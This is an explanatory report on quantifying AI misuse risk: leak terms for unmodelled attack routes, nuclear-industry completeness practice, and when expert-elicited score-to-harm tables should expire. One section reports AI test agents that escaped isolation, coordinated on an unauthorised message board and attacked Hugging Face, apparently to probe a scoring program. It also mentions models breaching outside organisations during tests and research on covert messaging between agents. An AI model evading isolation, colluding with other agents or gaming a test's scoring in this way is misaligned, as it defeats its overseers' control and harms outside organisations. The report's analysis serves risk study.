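A small leak matters more when an attack has several necessary steps. The three-step attack from the first section had a 4% chance of success and caused expected damage of $20 million a year. If 2% of attempts succeed by a route that bypasses those steps, the chance of success rises to 5.9% and the expected damage to almost $30 million a year.

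How much the leak changes AI's estimated contribution depends on whether AI makes the unlisted routes more likely to succeed. Take a step with a 20% chance of success without AI and 35% with it. A constant leak of 5% raises these to 24% and about 38%, so the increase due to AI falls only slightly, from 15 points to about 14. But if AI raises the leak from 1% to 10%, the chances become about 21% and 42%, and the increase is nearly 21 points. A modeller estimating how much AI adds to the risk therefore needs an estimate of the leak for each row of the table.

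The right size for a leak also depends on how finely the modeller divides the attack. Murray and colleagues note that an expert who judges a broad step, such as whether a state can break into a network, can draw on implicit knowledge of many routes. Once the modeller divides that step into specific techniques, the model will omit some of them. The omitted techniques get no probability, although the named ones may get more than before, as support theory predicts.

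Whole scenarios can be missing too. The types of attacker, target and attack in the method paper can be combined in 560 ways, and SaferAI modelled nine. Most of the others are implausible or nearly duplicate the nine, but the team also favoured scenarios with a historical record. Experts had told the team that AI might bring new combinations, including an AI agent as the attacker. Murray and colleagues judged that these were probably a fairly small part of the risk over the next twelve months.

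A leak term inside an existing scenario can't represent a new type of attacker. If nobody has yet carried out a certain kind of attack, the number of attackers and the expected damage are both zero. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the industrial controls of a uranium-processing plant. That attack can be named in advance, but they write that an entirely novel AI threat would need a different modelling approach. A modeller could add a catch-all scenario, but someone would have to choose its annual frequency and damage.

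### Where the number could come from

Experts can estimate the probability to keep for unmeasured capabilities, because they can consider future capabilities that aren't in any record. But the car experiment shows that people can overlook causes missing from the fault tree they are given. The organisers can reduce this problem by having each expert list possible causes of harm before seeing the risk model. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues suggest a version that takes more work, in which several experts build their own risk models and then look for a consensus.

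Independent lists also give a rough estimate of how many routes are missing. If one expert lists 12 routes, another lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists, the first expert found 80% of the second expert's routes. If the first expert also found 80% of all routes, there are 15 in total. The two experts together listed 14, so one is missing. But experts who read the same reports tend to overlook the same routes, which makes this estimate too low. The estimate also doesn't show how likely the missing route is, and it could be the most likely of all.

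The owner can check an old list against later incidents instead of asking experts. Suppose analysts publish a list of attack types, and 3 of the next 40 serious incidents don't fit any of them. The unlisted share is 7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 20%. This is the most direct test of whether a list is complete, but it only works if nobody has changed the list since the incidents. It also misses attacks that victims don't disclose, and it counts a minor incident the same as a disaster.

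I. J. Good published the Good–Turing estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind, without needing an old list, by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If 40 incidents include six kinds seen once, the estimate is 6/40, or 15%. This works because if we pick one of the 40 at random and treat it as the next incident, there is a 6 in 40 chance that its kind doesn't appear among the other 39.

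The result depends on how analysts sort the incidents. If they decide that two of the six one-off incidents were of the same kind, four one-off incidents remain and the estimate falls to 10%. If they treat every incident as unique, the estimate rises to 100%. The method also assumes that future incidents come from the same mix as past ones, but a new AI capability could change that mix.

Neither incident-based figure is a leak term. A 15% Good–Turing estimate means that about 15% of incidents are of new kinds, whereas a 15% leak means a 15% chance of such an incident every year. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, a 14.5% annual chance of an incident of a known kind corresponds to an average of 0.157 a year. If known kinds make up 85% of all incidents, the average for all kinds is 0.184 a year, which gives a 16.8% annual chance of at least one incident. Using 15% directly as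 the leak would give 27.3%.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) take another approach in *Probing the Improbable*, which concerns calculations of very unlikely disasters. They point out that a calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. If A means that the argument is sound, then

P(H) = P(H | A) × P(A) + P(H | not A) × P(not A)

If a risk model is flawed, the chance of harm is unknown but can't exceed 100%. For a model that gives 14.5% and has a 10% chance of being seriously flawed, the upper bound is therefore 0.145 × 0.9 + 0.1, or about 23%. The bound is most useful when the calculated probability is tiny. If a model gives one in a billion but has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the bound is about one in a thousand, and the calculation can't justify more confidence than that. If the AI risk model that gives 14.5% had an even chance of being seriously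 flawed, the bound would be 57%, which is too high to be of much use. Flawed models can also overstate risk, so the bound isn't an estimate of what the model leaves out.

| Treatment of unlisted causes | Annual chance of an incident |
|---|---|
| Leak of zero | 14.5% |
| 3 of 40 incidents fit no listed type | 15.6% |
| Good–Turing estimate of 15% | 16.8% |
| Experts choose a 5% leak | 18.8% |
| 10% chance that the model is seriously flawed | At most 23% |

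All of these inputs are invented, so the order of the rows has no general meaning.

### How nuclear engineers handle an incomplete list

Nuclear engineers have worked with incomplete fault trees for decades. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled several safety systems. A major American study of reactor risk, published in draft the year before, had paid little attention to fires, which analysts now model routinely.

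The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2017) (PRAs are probabilistic risk assessments) calls this problem completeness uncertainty. The guidance separates it from uncertainty about a model's numbers and uncertainty about its assumptions. It also distinguishes causes that analysts know about but have left out from causes nobody has thought of.

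When analysts know that a fault tree is missing a cause, they can estimate that cause's risk using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. If the risk is negligible even then, they can leave the cause out. Otherwise they can model it in detail or restrict the decision so that the cause doesn't affect it. For example, if the tree omits fires, a plant owner might drop the part of a proposed change that could affect fire risk.

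The guidance doesn't require a probability for causes nobody has thought of. Regulators rely instead on safety margins and on defence in depth, meaning several barriers that are unlikely to fail together. They also monitor plants after a decision and study near misses, which can reveal an overlooked cause before it leads to an accident.

AI companies could use the same approach, for example by restricting what a model under test can reach even when the estimated risk is low. They would have less experience to draw on than nuclear operators, because reactors change slowly and have run for thousands of reactor-years worldwide, while a leading AI model may be only a few months old.

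### The Hugging Face attack

According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a group of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July 2026. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own. They had been taking part in a test of hacking skill.

METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

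Someone using SaferAI's tables probably couldn't have predicted this. All nine scenarios had human attackers, and neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests what many agents do together. SaferAI chose benchmarks for their relevance to the steps in its scenarios, so when it left out a type of attack, it also left out any benchmark for it. METR's time-horizon tasks didn't test this either, as Witkin had noted that none of them involved other agents.

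Some published research did cover coordination. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could hide messages to one another in ordinary text, and *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scored groups of agents on joint tasks. But researchers set up the agents in these tests to hide messages or work together, whereas the agents in July coordinated without permission. SaferAI had no expert estimates for converting either kind of result into a chance of harm.

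Under the nuclear classification, the attack therefore involved a known possibility that the risk models had left out. Researchers had studied coordination between agents, and SaferAI's own advisers had named an AI agent as a possible attacker. A pessimistic calculation for that case could have shown whether it needed its own scenario. A leak term in the existing scenarios would not have covered the attack, because it would have changed only the success rate of human attackers.

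The attack happened within the twelve months for which Murray and colleagues had judged novel scenarios to be a fairly small part of the risk. This doesn't refute their judgement, because they measured risk as expected annual damage, and one incident isn't enough to tell how that damage divides between old and new kinds of attack.

The incident also shows how much a Good–Turing estimate depends on how analysts classify incidents. If they add it to the invented record of 40 incidents as a new kind, there are seven kinds seen once among 41 incidents, and the estimate rises from 15% to 17%. But on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. If analysts group those breaches with the Hugging Face attack as "models that attack outsiders during tests", the new kind has occurred four times. That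 leaves six kinds seen once among 44 incidents, and the estimate is 14%, lower than before the attacks. Analysts who emphasise the coordination would keep the Hugging Face attack separate, and both choices are defensible.

### An arbitrary number or zero

The main objection to a catch-all is that it is arbitrary. The owner of a table can make the total risk look acceptable or unacceptable by changing one number that nobody can check. A developer that chooses its own catch-all has a reason to keep it low. A company also can't use the extra probability to decide which defence to build, and including it may mislead readers into thinking that someone has analysed the unknown risks.

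Leaving out the catch-all is the same as setting it to zero, which can only lower the total. Murray and colleagues don't claim that zero is the true value. Its advantage is that everyone can see what it leaves out, provided the owner presents the result as "at least 14.5%". But people can easily drop the words "at least" when they copy the number into a summary.

For many decisions the owner doesn't need an exact catch-all. Suppose a regulator accepts an annual risk of up to 20%, and the listed scenarios come to 14.5%. The total reaches the limit if the leak is

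1 − 0.80 / 0.855 = 6.4%

The regulator can then ask experts whether unlisted causes have more or less than a 6.4% chance of producing an incident in a year. This is easier to answer than a request for a precise figure, though experts will still tend to answer too low if they have seen only the existing list. If the listed scenarios came to 3%, the leak would have to exceed 17% to change the decision, and a rough estimate would probably be enough. If they came to 19%, a leak of 1.2% would take the total to the limit, and none of the methods above can estimate a leak that precisely. In that case, the regulator would have better reason to require extra barriers than to keep refining the estimate.

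## Earthquake-hazard studies for nuclear plants: when an elicited table should expire

Experts' estimates go out of date even when the list of causes of harm is complete, so the owner of a score-to-harm table also has to decide when to stop using it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published guidance on when to replace earthquake-hazard studies for nuclear plants, which can remain in use for twenty years. An AI table may be usable for only a few months, so its owner has to start planning the next elicitation almost as soon as the last one ends.

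### How expert panels estimate earthquake hazard

A seismic-hazard study estimates how often the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. It uses one model for where earthquakes start, how large they are and how often they happen, and another for how strongly each would shake the site. For each source of earthquakes, analysts multiply the number of earthquakes a year by the share that would shake the site harder than the given level, then add up the results.

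Suppose one fault produces a large earthquake every 500 years on average, and 10% of these cause shaking above the level. The annual rate from that fault is 1/500 × 0.10 = 0.0002. A second fault produces one every 2,500 years, and half cause shaking above the level, so its rate is also 0.0002. The total is 0.0004 a year, or once in 2,500 years. If experts give a 40% weight to the theory that the first fault produces one only every 1,000 years, the total falls to 0.00036. For nuclear plants, analysts usually look at stronger shaking, which occurs once in 10,000 to 100,000 years.

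Large earthquakes are rare in the central and eastern United States, so analysts can't estimate their probabilities by counting past ones. Two major studies of the region in the 1980s relied on expert judgment, and their results differed significantly, according to the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018). In the mid-1990s the NRC, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better method, now known as the SSHAC process.

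In a full SSHAC study, resource experts explain the data and proponent experts defend their own theories. A team of evaluators weighs both and builds the model, while a peer-review panel comments throughout. The participants meet in three workshops, on the data, on competing models and on preliminary results.

The evaluators have to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", not just the theory they favour. That includes minority views that a competent specialist could still defend. The 58% average from SaferAI's pilot, by contrast, matched the views of neither of its two groups of experts. A SSHAC study could keep both groups' views as separate, weighted branches of the model.

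There are four levels of study. Level 1 is the simplest, and the guidance calls for Level 3 or 4 at nuclear power plants.

### What counts as out of date

The NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) compares two ways to keep a study current. The owner can review it on fixed dates, or someone can assess new information as it appears. Continuous review takes new information into account sooner and suits fields that change quickly, but an organisation has to pay for it and keep qualified people available. The NRC also worried that frequent reviews might seem to threaten stable regulation, though it expected most new information to leave the hazard estimate about the same.

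The 2012 guidance recommends setting a fixed date for deciding whether a study needs an update. The NRC had too little experience to say how long a study stays valid. Only one high-level study had gone through the whole process twice. It estimated the volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada. Experts repeated it about 12 years later, and the result hardly changed. In one sense the repeat was unnecessary, but nobody could have been confident of that without doing at least part of the work.

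The 2018 guidance turns the decision into two steps. Analysts first carry out a Level 1 study with the latest data, models and methods. They then compare it with the existing study on six points:

- the available data, models and methods
- the inputs to the hazard calculation
- the calculated hazard
- the technical reasons behind the inputs
- how the hazard compares with what the plant's designers allowed for
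- how the resulting risk compares with safety targets

After this comparison, the owner can replace the study, revise part of it, refine a regional study for one site, correct a non-technical error, or change nothing. The NRC sets no numerical threshold for the difference and says the decision takes considerable expert judgement.

The fourth point is easy to overlook in an AI table. Suppose experts once said 35% because attackers lacked programming skill, and would still say 35% now, but because better defences have offset better models. The table's owner can no longer use the old reasons to defend the number or predict how it will change.

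### Replacing the studies of the 1980s

The Electric Power Research Institute's study of the central and eastern United States stayed in use for more than twenty years. Companies that applied to build reactors in the 2000s still started from it and used smaller Level 2 studies to update it for the areas around their sites.

These applications also showed that it was out of date, because the updated models sometimes gave higher hazards than regulators had assumed for existing plants nearby. The NRC opened a formal review of these higher estimates, Generic Issue 199. In September 2007 the US Geological Survey began a 13-month project on the lessons of past studies and how to update them, as updating became more important with the industry preparing new applications, according to USGS's *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*.

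Work on a replacement ran from 2008 to the end of 2011. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the nuclear utilities took part in this Level 3 study, which produced a new model of earthquake sources for the whole region. They published it in 2012.

Each site has its own figure for how much the hazard changed. In its account of Generic Issue 199, the NRC says newer data and models may give higher hazard estimates than before at some plants, and that the plants remain safe but need further analysis. After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, the NRC asked every American plant to re-evaluate its earthquake hazard. The accident gave regulators a strong reason to stop relying on old estimates, even though seismologists learned little from it about faults in Missouri.

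A hazard study needs both a source model and a model of how the ground shakes. A new ground-shaking model for eastern North America followed in 2018, according to a later NRC report. An owner who replaces one part of a risk model can therefore keep using an old version of another part for years.

Other nuclear rules set regular deadlines. Department of Energy facilities must review their assessments of earthquakes and other natural hazards at least every ten years, according to INL (2016), a report from the Idaho National Laboratory. *Assessing the need for an update of a probabilistic seismic hazard analysis* describes a review method that combines a Level 1 study with information about the risk to the facility. Federal regulations also require companies that hold the combined licence used for newer reactors to upgrade the plant's risk model every four years. That model covers equipment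 failures and human error as well as earthquakes.

### Review dates in the AI rules

AI companies and regulators have set much shorter intervals.

| Rules | Regular review | What prompts an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | A Risk Report every three to six months | A significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 version | The framework itself, at least once a year | New frontier models get their own capability tests |
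| EU Code of Practice | The company's framework at least every 12 months; the report on its most capable models at least every six | Reason to think that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds |

These dates apply to models, reports and company policies. None of the rules requires anyone to ask experts again what a benchmark score means, so a company could publish its report on time every six months and still look up each new model in the same table.

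Companies have also promised little monitoring of changes outside their own models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Ten of the 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% on monitoring changes in external risk.

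These scores measure what companies promised in writing. A company may do more than it promises, but outsiders can't check commitments that aren't written down. SaferAI adapted the scoring criteria from its own framework, so a company that manages risk differently could lose points for that. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since SaferAI produced the scores.

### How long a table lasts

The owner of a table can estimate its lifetime by dividing the usable headroom by the speed of the best models:

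lifetime = (R − S) / v

The table lasts (R − S) / v months, where S is the best current score, R is the score at which the owner will retire the table, and v is the number of points gained a month. If the best model scores 55%, the retirement score is 90% and scores rise by seven points a month, the table lasts (90 − 55) / 7 = 5 months. If a new elicitation takes three months, it has to start by the end of month two.

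The owner can also use a score as the trigger for a new elicitation. Scores will rise by 21 points during the three months the elicitation takes, so it has to start when the best score reaches 90 − 21 = 69%. A score is a better trigger than a date because it lets the owner react if progress speeds up. If scores rose by 14 points a month instead, the table would last only two and a half months, so the new three-month elicitation should have started two weeks before the table came into use.

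The retirement score, R, should be well below the highest score a model can honestly reach. On SWE-bench Verified, where faulty tests may have put that limit at about 84%, a retirement score of 90% would have been useless.

Cybench and ARC-AGI-3 (a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely) have enough scores to test the rule. The table below also gives a second version of the rule, in which the log-odds of success, rather than the percentage score, rise by the same amount each month. This should hold if ability grows steadily and scores follow an S-curve, as in item response theory. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (both 2026).

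| Benchmark | Scores available to the owner | Predicted time to 90%: straight line | Predicted time to 90%: S-curve | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | About 20% in February 2025, 55% at the end of September | 7 months | 9 months | 89% after two months, 100% after a little over four |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% in March 2026, 30.2% on 24 July | 8 months | Under 3 months | 62.7% after six weeks |

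The straight line gave too much time in both cases. For ARC-AGI-3 it predicted a score of about 40% on 3 September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The S-curve predicted about 66%, which is remarkably close. But for Cybench the S-curve did worse than the straight line, because one release raised the best score by 34 points. (The Cybench scores also come from slightly different sets of tasks.)

The 62.7% comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's standard software. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's context-management features. An owner who hadn't specified the software could have thought either that the table had over a month left or that it had already expired.

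FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, lasted longer. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Scores rose by an average of 6.6 points a month over those 14 months, and at that rate they would go from 5% to 90% in about 13 months. But nobody knew the rate at launch. An owner would have had to estimate it from older benchmarks, because a benchmark shows little about how fast models are improving when nearly all of them score close to zero.

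The two FrontierMath scores also come from different versions of the benchmark. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Part of the gain may therefore come from the corrections, and a table based on the original version would have needed checking then, regardless of how far scores were from the maximum.

Three benchmarks are too few to choose the best formula, but they suggest calculating the lifetime both ways, taking the shorter result, and allowing for one unusually large jump. If the retirement score is 90% and elicitation takes three months while scores rise seven points a month, the trigger is 69%. Allowing 15 points for a jump lowers it to 54%. A table that starts at 55% would already be past that trigger, so its owner would need to begin the next elicitation at once or choose a harder benchmark.

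The earthquake studies never had this problem. The replacement for a study that had lasted more than twenty years took four years to prepare, less than a fifth of the old study's lifetime. In the AI example, preparation takes three months of a five-month lifetime.

### Why experts shouldn't set the date

Asking the experts when models will reach the top of the table may not work well, because past forecasts of this kind have put the date much too late. In a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters, most participants thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 matched such a team in April 2025, within months of the survey.

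Halstead and Righetti of GovAI surveyed experts and superforecasters (forecasters with excellent records) for *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026). In the first round, the median expert expected AI to give a large number of hackers a particular dangerous ability in 2032, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2030. Claude Mythos Preview appeared soon after the survey ended. On a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Halstead and Righetti now consider the forecasts too conservative, although they haven't established that any model has reached the survey's threshold.

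An expiry date based on such forecasts could have been five years too late. But a conditional estimate can still be right when the forecast of a capability's arrival is wrong. The biology experts put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Once o3 matched them, readers could use the second figure without waiting for another survey. That estimate still deserves a check, because people who expect a capability in the 2030s may not have thought carefully about a world that has it much sooner.

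### Triggers and false alarms

The lifetime rule covers only saturation, so the owner also needs triggers that don't depend on the score.

| Trigger | What it can reveal | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The best score reaches a set level | Models are approaching the ceiling | The score rose because answers had leaked |
| The benchmark changes version | Scores no longer match the rows | The owner can convert the old scores |
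| An incident occurs | A missing scenario, or an ability the benchmark doesn't test | The experts had already allowed for such an event |
| Defences shift | The same skill now does more or less harm | Attackers find a way round the new defence within weeks |

Different alarms call for different responses. After METR's March 2026 correction, a table's owner could simply have moved models to their corrected rows. The Hugging Face attack called more for a new scenario with AI agents as the attackers than for new estimates about human attackers.

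Shifts in defences are the hardest to define in advance. A software company might fix thousands of flaws with AI's help, which would make the table's estimates too high. But many customers install fixes late, so attacks may keep succeeding for months. The table's owner could track how long organisations take to install important fixes, and review the table if the typical delay halves or doubles.

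False alarms waste money and, more importantly, experts' time. SaferAI says that one complete scenario with human experts costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. Suppose triggers go off six times a year and four of them are false alarms. Six full elicitations would cost $60,000 and take a panel 48 weeks. If the owner instead starts each time with a one-week, $1,000 check, and these checks dismiss all four false alarms, the total falls to $26,000 and 22 weeks. This follows the NRC's idea of doing a Level 1 study first.

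The check could also dismiss a real change, so the owner has to compare the cost of a false alarm with the cost of missing a real change. In the linking example, the table gave expected damage of $35 million a year when the true figure might have been $47 million. If a new elicitation led to safeguards that prevented even 1% of the $12 million difference, it would save $120,000, twelve times its cost. On those figures, it would be worth running even if nine alarms in ten were false, though finding experts who will keep answering is a harder problem than justifying the cost.

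A standing panel would help with that, because its owner wouldn't have to recruit people each time and could see whether the same person had changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on the ninth wave of a survey that puts new questions to such a panel, made up of experts and forecasters.

### No expiry dates so far

No published AI harm table appears to have an expiry date. SaferAI's risk models cover the next twelve months, Halstead and Righetti estimated damage in 2026, and the biology survey asked about 2028. These periods define which attacks the estimates cover, but they don't set a date after which the estimates should no longer be applied to new models. SaferAI's top row was out of date well before its twelve months had passed.

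Benchmarks could also carry expiry dates. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines a reliable benchmark as one that can inform decisions in a stated setting "for a specified amount of time". The paper scores 26 benchmarks on five qualities, including longevity, and finds that every benchmark has a significant risk of misleading users on at least one of them. Developers who can run a test as often as they like can easily tune a model to it, which threatens the benchmark's longevity. The benchmark's owner can reduce this threat by refusing to run evaluations on demand.

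A usable label for a table might read: "Elicited in October 2025. Review when any model scores 69%, when the benchmark changes, or by 1 March 2026, whichever comes first. Do not use for models that score above 90%." The last sentence matters most because it still applies if the owner runs out of money or loses interest. A developer that owns its table should publish the label before it tests a new model. Otherwise it could see an inconvenient result and then decide that the trigger was a false alarm.

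### Asking experts about each new model

Another option is to do without the table. In an online discussion of SaferAI's method, one critic proposed showing experts everything known about a new model and asking them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. He doubted that benchmark scores revealed much about Mythos Preview's likely effect.

He also objected to multiplying separate estimates. If AI makes an attack very profitable, more criminals will attempt it, and if losses grow, companies will spend more on defence. A model that treats the number of attacks, their success and their damage as independent leaves out both reactions. An expert who estimates total damage can account for both.

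The SaferAI team replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. They cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking up a question gave better estimates than asking for the total, but accepted that the studies are old and may not apply to AI. Unlike a single total, a detailed model also shows which step of an attack contributes most to the risk. Experts who give only a total may each be imagining quite different attacks.

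The critic answered that agreement on narrow questions can hide disagreement about the risk. If experts agree on every step but not on the total damage, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and SaferAI's organisers had decided that themselves. This is a strong point. SaferAI accepts that its models don't capture such reactions well, and hopes to collect estimates of both the steps and the total damage, then use the totals to check the detailed model. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on this problem.

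Direct questions solve the problem of saturation, because experts can consider a model's full record instead of a score of 100% and account for abilities that the benchmark doesn't test. But the answers can't be ready before the model exists. If the elicitation took eight weeks, a company would have to delay the release or decide without the estimate. Anthropic alone released or previewed about ten models between November 2025 and November 2026.

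Comparisons between models would also become less reliable. The NRC points out that, for earthquakes, another group of equally qualified experts would give slightly different answers from the same data. If one panel expects $30 million of damage from an older model and another expects $36 million from its successor, the difference may come from the panels rather than the models. The organisers can reduce this by asking the new panel about the older model as well.

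Direct elicitation therefore works best for the occasional model that seems very different from its predecessors. For small upgrades, using a table that hasn't expired is faster and probably good enough.

### Describing the capability instead of the score

Halstead and Righetti avoided benchmark scores in a different way. They studied worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves between computers, and concentrated on those that destroy or lock up data. The main obstacle to building such a worm is obtaining an "elite exploit", an attack on widely used software that gives the attacker extensive control and spreads without any action by the user.

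They asked experts and superforecasters to suppose a study had found that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone, to develop such an exploit in three months of full-time effort. By default, anyone could download the model, and it had no safeguards. Each round had 17 to 21 respondents.

The median expert's estimate of the damage from these worms in 2026 rose from about $15 billion without further AI progress to $67 billion with the new capability. The median superforecaster's rose from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti think the starting figures are implausibly high, since they are about ten times what past worms would suggest. Using their own model, which breaks the risk into steps, they estimate an increase of roughly $1–10 billion a year. All the methods give a large increase, but its size remains very uncertain.

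In the formula behind the score-to-harm table, the experts estimate the chance of harm for a described level of skill, θ, so they don't have to guess which skills usually go with a score. A described skill level has no maximum score for models to reach, and the experts' estimates stay relevant when developers replace one benchmark with another.

Someone still has to find out whether a model meets the condition. The direct way is to give hackers the model for three months, but a better one may be available by then. In Anthropic's reports on Mythos Preview, Halstead and Righetti found no single exploit that met all their criteria, but they find it difficult to rule out that a freely available version without safeguards would meet the condition. A described capability therefore has the same difficulty as the rule-out tests, but the difficulty is easier to see than in a table that gives a number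 for every score.

The estimate can also become outdated. It is for 2026, and the same exploit will do less damage if companies learn to install fixes faster. Tying the estimate to a description protects it against saturated and leaked benchmarks, but its owner still needs to review it when incidents occur or defences change.

### Simulated experts as an alarm

A language model simulating several experts can fill in a table within hours, so the table's owner could repeat the exercise after every release. But SaferAI's simulated experts differed most from human experts at the top of the table, where saturation causes the most problems, so they are a poor replacement for people there.

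Simulated experts may still be useful for deciding when to ask people. Suppose they put an attack step at 24% when the human panel said 30%, and a month later, after reading about new models and defences, they say 32%. The table's owner shouldn't copy the 32% into it, but the rise of eight percentage points is a reason to call the panel, because an error that stays the same from month to month doesn't affect the size of the rise.

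The error may change over time, however. If the owner switches to a newer language model for the simulation, the answers may change because the new model reasons differently, even though the risk hasn't changed. If the owner keeps the old model, its information about current attacks will become increasingly out of date, except for what the organisers supply. When switching, the owner can run both models on the same material and treat the difference between their answers as the effect of the switch.
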